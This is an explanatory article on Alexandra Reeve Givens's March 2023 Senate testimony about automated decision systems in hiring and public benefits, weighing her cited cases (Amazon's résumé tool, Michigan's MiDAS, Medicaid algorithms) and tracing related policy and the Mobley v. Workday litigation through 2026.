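# Alexandra Reeve Givens's Testimony on AI to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, March 8, 2023

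## The hearing and how it came about

On March 8, 2023, Alexandra Reeve Givens, a lawyer who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), told the US Senate Homeland Security Committee that people were already losing jobs and public benefits because of automated systems, and that government had to deal with this first. Near the end of the hearing, the chairman asked about artificial general intelligence, a far more capable kind of AI that did not yet exist. She declined to guess how likely it was and returned to the existing harms.

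The hearing, "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities", began at 10 a.m. and lasted ninety minutes. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired it, and Givens was one of three witnesses. Like most people who testify before Congress, she spoke for a few minutes and also submitted written testimony. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's printed record of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains her spoken statement and her answers to the senators. *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2023) makes the same case in eighteen pages, with 47 footnotes.

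### AI in March 2023

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT about three months before the hearing and had not yet released its next model, GPT-4. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, AI was "at the center of debate", partly because of ChatGPT. A House subcommittee held its own AI hearing later the same day, NTD reported.

People had not yet decided what to make of the chatbot. One senator read out a claim that it had scored 1020 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which supposedly made it more intelligent than 75 percent of people. Another witness, a computer scientist, warned that its answers sounded plausible but could easily be false. A third thought the public was wrong to focus on its poems and short stories, because the same models could also write software, and a growing share of programmers already used them to do so.

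Givens drew her cases from the previous ten years, and they involved résumé screeners and benefits software that had nothing to do with chatbots. She mentioned ChatGPT once at the hearing, as something businesses were deciding whether to build into their products, and not at all in her written testimony. Her testimony would have been much the same if OpenAI had never released a chatbot.

### The committee and its earlier AI laws

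The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs oversees the Department of Homeland Security and the running of the federal government, including its workforce, contracts and internal rules. Brown University's *Guardrails needed for responsible deployment of AI, Brown researcher tells Congress* (2023) describes it as the Senate's "primary oversight committee". The committee has considerable influence over what software federal agencies buy, but very little over how private employers screen résumés. A large part of Givens's testimony concerned private employers, so she asked committees "of other jurisdictions" to take up the work as well.

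On the government's own use of AI the committee had a record already. Three of the laws that had come through it matter here:

- The *AI in Government Act of 2020* told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, to write guidance on how they should buy and use AI. As Givens described it, the guidance had to cover how to assess and reduce bias.
- The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), which President Biden signed that October, gave OMB a year to set up AI training for the officials who plan, buy and manage federal systems. The course had to explain how AI works and what risks it carries, "including discrimination and risks to privacy". The Defense Department was exempt.
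- The Advancing American AI Act, also of 2022, built on the first of these. The text on GovInfo, the government's online archive, lists further matters for OMB to weigh when it wrote the guidance. The Act also gave OMB a year to find a way of making AI contracts follow that guidance.

Peters had led the third and co-sponsored the second. By the time Givens testified, the committee had told the executive branch to write rules and train its buyers, but much of that work was unfinished. Her requests to the committee relied heavily on that work.

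### The witnesses

Givens had been chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee. She then became the founding executive director of the Institute for Technology Law and Policy at Georgetown University's law school, and later president and chief executive of CDT. Senator Alex Padilla of California, who sat on both the Judiciary and Homeland Security committees, asked her about copyright at the hearing, and she said she had no solution.

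CDT, then 28 years old, is a nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan. It works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology, covering commercial data, government surveillance, online speech, and software in schools and public services. It is an advocacy group, so the testimony is best read as advocacy by someone who knows the field. Several footnotes cite CDT's own reports, and others cite newspapers, court settlements and academic papers that anyone can check.

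Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had recently worked in the White House science office, where he helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles for automated systems. In *Remarks delivered by Suresh Venkatasubramanian* (2023), he explained how systems that learn from data go wrong and asked Congress to write into law protections that apply to private companies as well as government.

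Jason Matheny was president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization with close ties to the defense and homeland security departments. He had earlier run the American intelligence community's research agency. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) discussed cyber weapons, disinformation, engineered pathogens and competition with China, and proposed eight steps for security agencies.

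Givens's testimony overlapped a great deal with Venkatasubramanian's, and her written statement refers readers to his for more examples. Matheny spoke on a different subject. Givens neither warned about bioweapons, as Matheny did, nor flatly dismissed worries about general AI, as Venkatasubramanian did, though news coverage sometimes groups all three together as "the experts".

### The dispute over Jordan Peterson

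Before the witnesses spoke, the senators argued about the absence of Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist and best-selling author with conservative views on cultural questions. Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, had another hearing that morning, and on the Thursday before he had asked Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to stand in for him. Johnson had recently watched a long video in which Peterson discussed AI with two guests, and he wanted Peterson to testify. Peterson agreed to do so by video link, but Peters refused to allow it.

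Peters cited timing and equal treatment. His staff had started work on the hearing a month earlier, he said, and had repeatedly asked Paul's office for a Republican witness. They finally set a deadline of that same Thursday, but Peterson's name didn't arrive until 8 p.m. on Friday, two business days before the hearing. He added that witnesses had appeared in person for well over a year, and that every one of them first sat for an interview with staff from both parties, as the three at the table had done. "We are not blocking," Peters said, and Peterson was welcome to testify on those terms, that day or at a later hearing.

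Johnson thought this "simply not credible". The room had the equipment, and in his six years as chairman of the same committee, witnesses had often come late and testimony had rarely reached him more than a day ahead. He also objected to the interview itself, arguing that the minority has a right to its own witness and that letting the majority vet that person gives it a veto. He said Peters's side had given other reasons over the weekend, including "talk about some book", and he called the whole explanation a pretext. He said he could not guess the real motive, but then suggested it was ideological. He announced that no Republicans would attend.

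On social media, Peterson wrote that a Democratic staff member had accused him of "promoting child abuse" and that this was why the committee had turned him away, according to The Daily Wire's *Dems Block Jordan Peterson From Testifying At Senate Hearing*. The Daily Wire hosts Peterson's show, and the article's only evidence for the claim is his own account. At the hearing, Peters did not respond to Johnson's remark about other reasons.

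The two senators hardly disagreed on the basic events. Peterson's name came late, with a request for video testimony, which Peters refused. Johnson conceded that he could not speak for Paul, whose office had let a month go by, which supports Peters's complaint. But by that Friday night an invitation to appear in person was of little use, because only two working days remained for an interview and a trip to Washington. Peters more or less granted this, saying, "It was a time constraint." Neither account establishes whether anyone on his staff was also glad to be rid of Peterson.

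Johnson accepted the offer of a future hearing, told Peters to get on with this one, and walked out (The Washington Times, 2023). *Peters Convenes Hearing to Examine Potential Risks and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence*, the press release issued that day by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, does not mention the quarrel.

Johnson read from Peterson's statement instead of giving an opening speech, and had the full text printed in the appendix to the hearing record. Most of the statement concerned surveillance, deepfakes and the danger of a Chinese-style social credit system. Closer to Givens's subject, Peterson also wrote that machines should never have the authority to punish people or to limit their economic activities. Taken literally, that would forbid much of the software Givens described, whereas she asked for testing, disclosure and a human being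 to appeal to. A year later Peterson made a related argument to a House committee, warning of "tremendous danger in too much security", according to UnHerd (2024).

### A hearing with one side in the room

The committee's printed record lists two Republicans as present, Johnson and Rick Scott of Florida. Johnson left before the witnesses took their oath, and Scott does not speak in the transcript. The senators who asked questions were Peters, Richard Blumenthal, Maggie Hassan, Padilla and Jacky Rosen, all Democrats, and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, an independent.

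No Republican challenged anything Givens said at the hearing, and the other senators were not inclined to. Blumenthal thanked her for her work with his office. Peters asked what a responsible AI system would look like, Hassan asked about workers, and Sinema asked how well federal agencies were doing. These were fair questions, but they let her explain her position without having to defend it. Nobody asked how common the failures were compared with the cases where software worked, what mandatory testing would cost a small company, or whether human recruiters and caseworkers did any better. Nobody asked about any of the cases she had cited, although the worst, an unemployment system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, came from the chairman's own state.

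Republicans might not have opposed Givens outright. She had written her testimony with them in mind, pointing out that Republican appointees to the federal employment discrimination agency had given the same warning about hiring software, that both President Trump and President Biden had signed orders on the government's use of AI, and that a privacy bill with a testing requirement had support from both parties. Any disagreement would probably have been about new duties for private business. R Street, a free-market think tank, and the research institute Data & Society filed written statements for the record, but this gave them no chance to ask follow-up questions. Judging the strength of her evidence requires looking at the cases themselves.

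### Some terms

Givens spoke broadly of "AI or automated systems." An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes a decision about a person, and it may not be AI in the sense most people have in mind. She called settings high-risk when such a decision affects someone's rights or opportunities, as in hiring, housing, lending and public benefits.

A state agency that wants to catch fraud in unemployment claims could write a rule that flags every claim where the worker and the employer report different earnings. Anyone who reads that rule can see that an employer's typing error would make an honest worker a suspect. The agency could instead use machine learning. It would collect thousands of old claims, each labeled honest or fraudulent, and a program would adjust a large set of internal numbers until its predictions matched the labels as closely as possible. The program would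 then score new claims with a rule that no programmer wrote and that often none could state. Venkatasubramanian called such systems "algorithms for making algorithms". He added that many products sold as AI use decades-old statistical methods.

When something goes wrong, an investigator can demand to see a fixed rule, but if the system learned its rule from data, the investigator has to test how it treats different people and examine the old data too. If past officials searched harder for fraud among some groups than others, the labels in that data reflect the bias, and the new system learns it. More of the same data does not help, as Venkatasubramanian told Peters.

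Givens also told the committee that companies must keep testing AI tools because the tools learn and change as people use them. That description was a little too broad. Venkatasubramanian said that only some tools keep adapting, and many stay the same until somebody retrains them. Givens's conclusion still holds, because a system that never changes can fail when a new employer uses it on different applicants.

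Under disparate impact, a theory in American civil rights law, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls harder on a protected group, such as women or a racial minority, without adequate justification. If a hiring test passes 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women, for example, the women can challenge it without proving that the employer meant to exclude them. The employer then has to show that the test measures something the job requires, and may still lose if another test would work as well with a smaller gap. The theory suits software well because it is very hard to prove that anyone intended a program's bias. Givens relied on it when she argued that agencies could act against discriminatory AI under existing laws.

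Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Peters called it "human-like" when he raised it in the last question of the morning. People who use the term disagree about which tasks a system would have to do and how well, so two experts can expect much the same technology but give very different dates for AGI.

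## The harms she described, and what is known about them

Givens's cases concern hiring software that private employers buy and benefits software that states run. The evidence for them is uneven. Courts ruled on some, and Michigan paid $20 million over another, but at least one is an anecdote that nobody can check.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Hiring software was already common by 2023. Givens cited a survey in which nearly one in four organizations reported using automation or AI in personnel work. Some products scan résumés or analyze video interviews, and others have applicants play games that supposedly measure qualities such as "humility". Vendors often study a company's successful employees and build the software to find applicants with the same traits.

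Amazon tried this with résumés. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project, based on anonymous accounts given to Reuters by five people who knew about it. The team, based in Edinburgh, started in 2014 and wanted software that would give each applicant one to five stars, the way shoppers rate products. It built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using résumés from the previous ten years and some 50,000 terms from them. By 2015 the company knew that the ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs favored men.

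Dastin does not say exactly what the models had to predict, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 old résumés, 900 from men and 100 from women, and that it hired 90 of the men (10 percent) and 5 of the women (5 percent), or 9.5 percent of all applicants. Engineers label each résumé "hired" or "not hired", remove the names, and have a program work out which words go with being hired. The word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", appears on 40 résumés, and the company hired two of those applicants, or 5 percent. Because that is below the overall rate, the program gives the word a negative weight, and the next woman whose résumé includes it loses points. The program's scores reproduce the company's old hiring pattern even though nobody told it anyone's sex.

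Deleting the word does not help much, because many other words carry the same information. Amazon's models marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés, and gave little weight to the programming skills that most applicants listed. The team neutralized the terms it had found but could not be sure that the models would not use other terms to sort people.

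Hiring software can disadvantage women even if the company using it has never treated them unfairly. If the software favors résumés that resemble those of current staff, and most of the staff are men, anything typical of women's résumés will look unusual. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, called it "virtually guaranteed" that such a tool reproduces the makeup of the existing workforce. Venkatasubramanian told the senators that the company in this story had "gender biased hiring practices", but Dastin reported only that most of the résumés came from men.

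Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides being biased, the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and produced nearly random results, so bias may not have been the decisive problem. It is unclear whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations, though never at those alone, and Amazon did not dispute that.

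In her written testimony, Givens accurately described a tool that Amazon "was developing" and then scrapped. She was less precise in her spoken testimony, where, according to the committee's record, she listed "hiring tools that systematically downgraded women's resumes" among harms that "have already arisen". The Amazon case shows how a model can come to penalize women, but it does not show that such a model kept women out of work.

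### "Jared", and an interview in German

The evidence for the story about Jared is much weaker. Givens said a résumé screener gave higher scores to applicants whose résumés contained the name Jared and the word "lacrosse." She took the story from a 2018 article in the business news site Quartz. *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), an article by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, gives a slightly different version, in which the name and a history of high school lacrosse were the two strongest predictors of job performance that the algorithm had found. Neither version identifies the vendor, the employer or whoever examined the software.

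Something like the story Givens told could easily happen. If a company has thirty star employees and a program compares thousands of details about them, some of those details will match by chance. But Givens didn't say whether the tool ever screened a real applicant or what became of it, so her story should be treated only as an illustration.

The interview in German is better documented. *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, published by MIT Technology Review in 2021, describes how journalists advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher through two vendors, MyInterview and Curious Thing. One of the journalists, Hilke Schellmann, applied and read aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics in her MyInterview session. The software transcribed her German as English nonsense, starting with "So humidity is desk a beat-up," and rated her a 73 percent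 match for the job, in the top half of the applicants the journalists had recruited.

A psychologist working with MyInterview said the program had inferred personality traits from her voice rather than from the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, who studies workplace psychology at Rice University, replied that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality and that employers cannot use it for hiring. Givens also raised a legal concern, because voices vary with age, sex, nationality and disability.

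Givens left out the other half of the experiment, which is arguably worse. Curious Thing's software graded English competency. Schellmann scored 8.5 out of 9 in a normal interview and 6 out of 9 both times she read the German text. A personality score is hard to prove wrong, but someone who speaks no English in an interview has not shown that she speaks it well. The company's chief technology officer said no one had tested the system in German before.

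One person took these interviews for a job that did not exist. The interviews show that two products on the market could fail absurdly, but not how often employers passed over good applicants because of them. MIT Technology Review also acknowledged that such tools may turn out to be less biased than human interviewers, which Givens did not mention.

### More recent research on hiring

Newer hiring tools use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They can do things that the products in Givens's testimony could not, but they still have the older problem of scoring the wrong thing. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes a test using 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations, with requirements based on O\*NET, a US database of jobs. Each occupation had two qualified candidates, two borderline ones and two who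 fell short. The researchers wrote up each candidate in several styles, discarded any version that altered the facts, and gave the rest to the screening software. As the title indicates, the results depended partly on presentation, even though the candidate's competence stayed the same.

By contrast, Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025) reports research led by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business in which applicants who spoke to an AI voice agent were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer than those who spoke to a human recruiter. This difference is relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 applicants got an offer after a human interview, 112 would get one after an AI interview. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also more likely to turn up for work and still be there after 30 days. Given a choice, 78 percent of applicants picked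 the AI.

That result would surprise anyone who knew only Givens's examples, and it is a good reason not to treat all hiring software as broken. It is much weaker evidence about discrimination, her main concern, because applicants as a whole can gain while one group among them loses, and a test of writing style is not a test for bias by race or sex. The Booth researchers also worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company with a commercial interest in recruiting.

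### Michigan's fraud accusations

The government cases are stronger because people lost money. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. Givens wrote that it wrongly classified the applications of between 20,000 and 40,000 people as fraudulent. At the hearing she gave only the upper figure, "up to 40,000". The state took money from paychecks and bank accounts, and some people went bankrupt. Many had claimed unemployment benefits because they were already short of money.

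Givens blamed "errors in database linkage", among other things, but did not say which links had failed. To check claims, an agency has to connect a worker's file with the employer's payroll reports and compare the same weeks in each. Suppose a worker earns $3,900 in January, loses the job and honestly claims benefits from February on. The employer reports $3,900 for the quarter. If the software spreads that sum evenly over thirteen weeks, the worker seems to have earned $300 a week while claiming to have no job. The worker is then falsely accused even though both databases are accurate. A caseworker could probably correct the mistake with one phone call, if the call is made before the state takes the money.

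An error rate cannot be calculated from her figures because she did not say how many people MiDAS accused in total. If it accused 50,000, between 40 and 80 percent of the accusations were false, compared with 5 to 10 percent if it accused 400,000. The higher rate would mean that the system barely worked, and the lower that it worked most of the time but lacked a check on its mistakes. The difference matters a good deal to a state deciding whether to repair or scrap such a system, though it hardly matters to the people wrongly accused.

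In October 2022, after seven years of litigation, Michigan announced a $20 million settlement of a class action. Split equally among everyone Givens counted, this would be $500 to $1,000 each, which is little compensation for a bankruptcy. She mentioned similar failures in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia. She wrote that advocates wanted agencies to offer a quick appeal to a human being before garnishing anyone's wages, a safeguard that would have helped in Michigan whatever the error rate was.

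### Face matching

Several states tried to stop fraud earlier by checking applicants' identities. An applicant took a selfie, and software compared it with the photo on the person's driver's license. This one-to-one matching is easier than searching for a face among millions, as police systems do. Givens left police uses out of her testimony.

Her practical objection was that the check shut out honest people. Some did not know how to take a good enough selfie, or had no phone that could, and waited days or weeks for a person to confirm their identity. The largest example in Givens's footnotes comes from California, which suspended 1.4 million unemployment accounts one New Year's Eve and told the holders to verify themselves through ID.me, a private company. Many found this difficult and went weeks without benefits. The 1.4 million figure counts suspended accounts, not people the software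 failed to recognize.

She also worried about accuracy, since some systems work less well for certain groups. Her main citation was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. She acknowledged in a footnote that one-to-one matching raises different accuracy concerns and that some face recognition had improved. She still argued that agencies should test for differences between groups.

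Better phones or more accurate software would not solve the separate problem of privacy. People can't replace a stolen faceprint the way they can change a stolen password. "I am not changing my face any time soon," she told Peters. A government that has collected millions of faces to pay benefits might later let the police use them.

Givens acknowledged the fraud, writing that organized groups had attacked many states' benefit programs during the pandemic. She proposed better cybersecurity and other ways for people to prove their identity. She did not estimate how much fraud the face checks had prevented, and without that figure it is impossible to say whether they did more harm than good. Either way, an agency could have offered a quick alternative to people without a good phone.

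### Medicaid home care

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, also pays for help at home so that disabled people can live independently. Some states used algorithms to decide who qualified or how much help each person got. In a 2020 report, CDT examined court rulings from Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia, which found that such programs had violated recipients' constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to give people a fair chance to object before it takes something away from them.

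Givens summarized the courts' reasons as errors in the tools' design, a lack of explanation, and the lack of a person who could review the result. These problems are closely connected. A woman whose care drops from forty hours a week to twenty-five cannot object effectively unless she knows which answer on which form caused the cut. If the agency's staff don't know either, an appeal won't help her. People lost funding for care they needed to keep living at home.

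These rulings are the most solid evidence in the testimony, because the states had lawyers and strong reasons to defend themselves. But Givens covered all four in one sentence and did not say which state had made which mistake. The grounds she listed would still allow a state to use a formula that was sound, that officials could explain, and that someone had the power to overrule.

### Her four lessons

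Givens drew four lessons from the hiring cases, and most of them fit the benefits cases too. The first was scale. A prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants he or she reviews, whereas a faulty program treats every applicant the same way and, if many companies buy it, can shut a person out of a whole industry. This is right, but scale also has an advantage she did not mention, which is that one program is easier to test than a thousand managers. Human recruiters discriminate too, and Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the French government sends employers fake applications under ethnic names to catch those who do. Amazon noticed the bias in its tool within about a year, and few companies know as much about their own interviewers' biases.

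Givens argued that these tools also harm their buyers. An employer who pays for a bad screening tool misses good applicants and may break the law, often with no way to judge the product beforehand. Vendors publish statements about their testing, but Givens thought many of these statements fell far short. CDT had examined one from HireVue, which sells video interviews, and concluded that the qualities the company said it measured had little to do with the duties of particular jobs. In Michigan, the state was the buyer, and it paid for both the software and the settlement.

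Givens also said that people often do not know that software is assessing them. A rejected applicant gets a polite email, if anything, and has no reason to suspect a program. This affects her own evidence too. The Amazon story came out because insiders talked to a reporter, the German interview because journalists staged it, and the benefits cases because people noticed that their money was gone. A program that rejected qualified applicants without anyone noticing would probably never make the news, and neither would one that treated them well. Her cases therefore show that serious failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common those failures are.

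The last lesson was that responsibility is hard to assign when one company designs a tool and many others use it, each in its own way. MyInterview, for example, supplied the software, but the hiring manager chose and ranked the traits that counted. If the result is discriminatory, the vendor and the manager can each blame the other's part in it. Vendors also tend to say that their products only assist people. After Bavarian journalists found that glasses and video backgrounds changed the scores given by Retorio, another interview company, one of its founders said, "It's not an automatic filter." But an employer with 2,000 applications buys such a tool to avoid looking at them all. Later lawsuits against hiring-software vendors raised the question of who is liable.

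### Whether these systems were AI

A skeptic could object that much of this has nothing to do with AI. MiDAS and the home-care programs relied largely on fixed rules and formulas, which governments have used in software for decades. If so, Givens's worst cases provide little evidence about machine learning, and her best example of machine learning going wrong is a tool that Amazon abandoned.

This is a fair point about the evidence. The Michigan case shows the danger of letting a computer accuse and punish people before anyone has checked the accusations, but it isn't evidence that systems trained on data are especially dangerous. Someone who heard about the case at a hearing on artificial intelligence could easily think it was. Givens's broader wording partly protected her from this criticism, but the headlines about the hearing used the term "AI".

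Her main argument still holds, because it was about decisions, whatever technique produces them. A family that loses its benefits is no better off because a programmer wrote the rule by hand. Fixed formulas also proved hard for the people affected to understand, even when the mathematics was simple. Anyone can read such a formula in principle, but courts found that states had failed to explain theirs.

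The distinction does matter to investigators, who can read a fixed rule but have to test a trained model. It also matters to anyone drafting a law, because a law that covered only machine learning would have missed MiDAS, while one that covered every automated calculation would include a payroll spreadsheet. Givens's focus on high-risk settings is a sensible way to avoid both problems, since it starts with what the software decides rather than how it works.

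Many AI tools do not keep learning in use, contrary to what Givens told the committee, but their accuracy can still get worse. For example, a fraud detector might catch 90 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 2 percent of honest ones. If 500 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 450 of those and 190 honest ones, so about 70 percent of the claims it flags are fraudulent. If only 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent a year later, the same program, unchanged, flags 90 of those and 198 honest ones, so fewer than a third of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

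Venkatasubramanian told Peters that agencies should re-evaluate their systems regularly in case "data shifts" had affected them. Givens wanted the same audits, but how to run them depends on whether the tool keeps learning. A tool that keeps learning may change the day after an audit, so someone has to monitor it almost constantly. If the tool is fixed, the agency can test it on a schedule and again whenever the population it serves changes, as the population on unemployment benefits did when the pandemic added millions of new people.

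## What she asked government to do, and what happened by 2026

Givens wanted federal agencies to give businesses better guidance on AI and to enforce existing laws. She wanted Congress to make companies test and document high-risk systems, and the government to set an example with the AI it bought and used. By December 2026, agencies had done a fair amount of what she asked and then reversed part of it. Congress had passed neither of the bills she recommended, and several states had written their own laws.

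Little of this can be credited to her, because much of what she asked for was already under way, many others were asking for it too, and no evidence links a later law or rule to her testimony.

Givens proposed no specific rule on two subjects the senators raised, children's online safety and copyright. When Blumenthal asked about children's safety, she agreed that companies should design their products responsibly, but worried that badly aimed rules could keep teenagers from information about reproductive care or gender identity. On copyright, she weighed the fears of artists whose work is used to train AI against the long American tradition of fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

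### Guidance for businesses

Givens's preferred guidance was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published that January. The framework is voluntary. A company that follows it works out where a system will be used and whom it could hurt, tests for those harms, and decides what to do about them, which may mean not using the system. Givens also praised the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for its concrete examples.

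Givens thought such documents were too general. A small firm choosing a résumé screener needs to know what a good test of one looks like. Without that, she wrote, the firm has to do its own analysis or trust the vendor. She asked NIST for "profiles" that fit the framework to particular circumstances. She also wanted the agencies responsible for employment, housing and education to write guidance for their own fields, because they know those fields and receive the complaints.

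NIST published a profile in July 2024, but it covered generative AI rather than a field such as hiring. A year later, the Trump administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website when President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, had gone further than most agencies by explaining how employers should check hiring software for unequal results under civil rights and disability law. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Givens had cited the disability document as an example of what she wanted agencies to do.

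Deleting guidance does not change the law it explained. An employer whose software illegally screens out disabled people is still just as liable, but has less help in recognizing the problem.

### Enforcing the laws that existed

Givens urged agencies to use their existing powers "even when faced with novel fact patterns." If a vendor exaggerates what its product can do, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to treat that as a deceptive trade practice. If the product has a disparate impact, it may violate civil rights law. At the hearing she said the Labor Department also had a role in workplace safety, mentioning warehouses where software directs workers' every motion.

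The FTC brought cases about exaggerated AI claims under both Biden and Trump. In September 2024 it announced five, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". In April 2025 it accused a company called Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate when tests showed 53 percent accuracy. These cases fit her request well, although they protect the people who buy a product more directly than the people it is used to evaluate.

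The federal government moved in the opposite direction on disparate impact. On April 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, Bloomberg Government reported. The order also covered housing and lending. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact.

This was a serious setback for her plan. But a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so workers and applicants can still sue on their own. *Mobley v. Workday* is the most important test of whether such suits can succeed.

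### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, about two weeks before the hearing. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and that all of them had turned him down, often within minutes. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined him.

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Workday says its customers choose whether to turn the feature on, and that they make the hiring decisions.

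The laws in question mainly bind employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. He argued that it was the employers' "agent", meaning they had handed part of their hiring to it. In July 2024 the court let the case go ahead on that theory, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) recounts. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that, if Mobley's account was right, the software was taking part in the decision rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. If Lin's reasoning survives, vendors will find it harder to shift responsibility to their customers, which Givens had feared they would do.

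In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations at that stage. Workday had objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that even if the plaintiffs were alleging widespread discrimination, that was no reason to leave people uninformed.

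Two rulings in 2026 let most of the case proceed. In March, Lin held that job applicants, like employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the opposite, so this ruling could be reversed on appeal (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed claims under California law, along with a claim that the software picks up signs of disability such as gaps in employment (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies all the claims and says its technology looks only at qualifications, but Amazon's abandoned résumé tool showed that this is not enough to rule out bias.

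In its strongest attack on the case, Workday asked Lin on November 10, 2026, to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to deny the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

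That comparison weakens the plaintiffs' case, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased. Most applications for most jobs fail, so a long list of rejections will look much the same with or without a biased tool. A better test would compare how the software scored older and younger applicants for the same jobs. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age at all, because the data the company had handed over did not include it.

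Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### What the two federal bills would have required

Givens's second group of requests was meant to produce that kind of evidence earlier. She recommended the Algorithmic Accountability Act and one part of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a broader privacy bill. As Givens summarized them, both would have made developers of high-risk systems disclose how their tools were designed, test those tools, and share the analysis, called an algorithmic impact assessment, with an outside regulator.

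The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required a company selling a résumé screener to, say, 200 employers to document the tool's purpose, training data and performance. The company would also have had to check whether the tool treated groups differently by characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability. For example, a test might show that the screener recommended 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 but only 180 of 1,000 similarly qualified applicants over 40. The older group's rate would be 60 percent of the younger group's, well under the 80 percent that American regulators have long used as a rough warning line. The company would have had to try to reduce the gap, record what it did, and send a summary to the FTC every year.

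The bill would have made the company and a regulator aware of the screener's gap, but it would not have banned the screener for having one.

The privacy bill covered hiring, Givens's main example, less well than her testimony suggested. It required yearly assessments only from very large holders of data, and it excluded information that employers collect from applicants purely for hiring. The bill might not have covered a résumé screener at all.

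Neither bill became law. The sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act reintroduced it in 2023 and again in 2025. The privacy bill had passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, and Givens expected its sponsors to bring it back in 2023, but they didn't. A successor appeared in 2024, but the committee canceled its vote that June. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that the country still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in November 2026, while 24 states had their own.

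### The case against her

No witness at the hearing argued against mandatory testing, but Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, did so in a letter included in the printed record. He credited America's lead in technology to a policy of letting people innovate without asking permission. He argued that Europe had done the opposite and had few large technology companies as a result.

Thierer (2023), in *Statement for the Record on "Artificial Intelligence"*, recommended judging AI systems by what they do rather than how they were designed. He wanted government to use existing laws before adding new ones, and to bring companies and critics together to keep improving voluntary standards. He warned that requiring AI to be perfectly transparent or explainable before launch would result in "endless bureaucratic delays and paperwork compliance burdens."

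Despite their differences, he and Givens both praised the NIST framework and wanted agencies to apply existing laws. She asked companies to analyze their high-risk tools and write down the results, not to provide perfect transparency, which would be much harder.

Givens and Thierer did disagree about whether companies should have to do this before anyone has shown harm. The best reply to Thierer is Givens's point that neither applicants nor regulators can usually see these tools at work, since judging outcomes under existing law requires someone to be able to see them. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues) that existing law already covers AI hiring tools, but also that vendors are unlikely to reveal many details about them.

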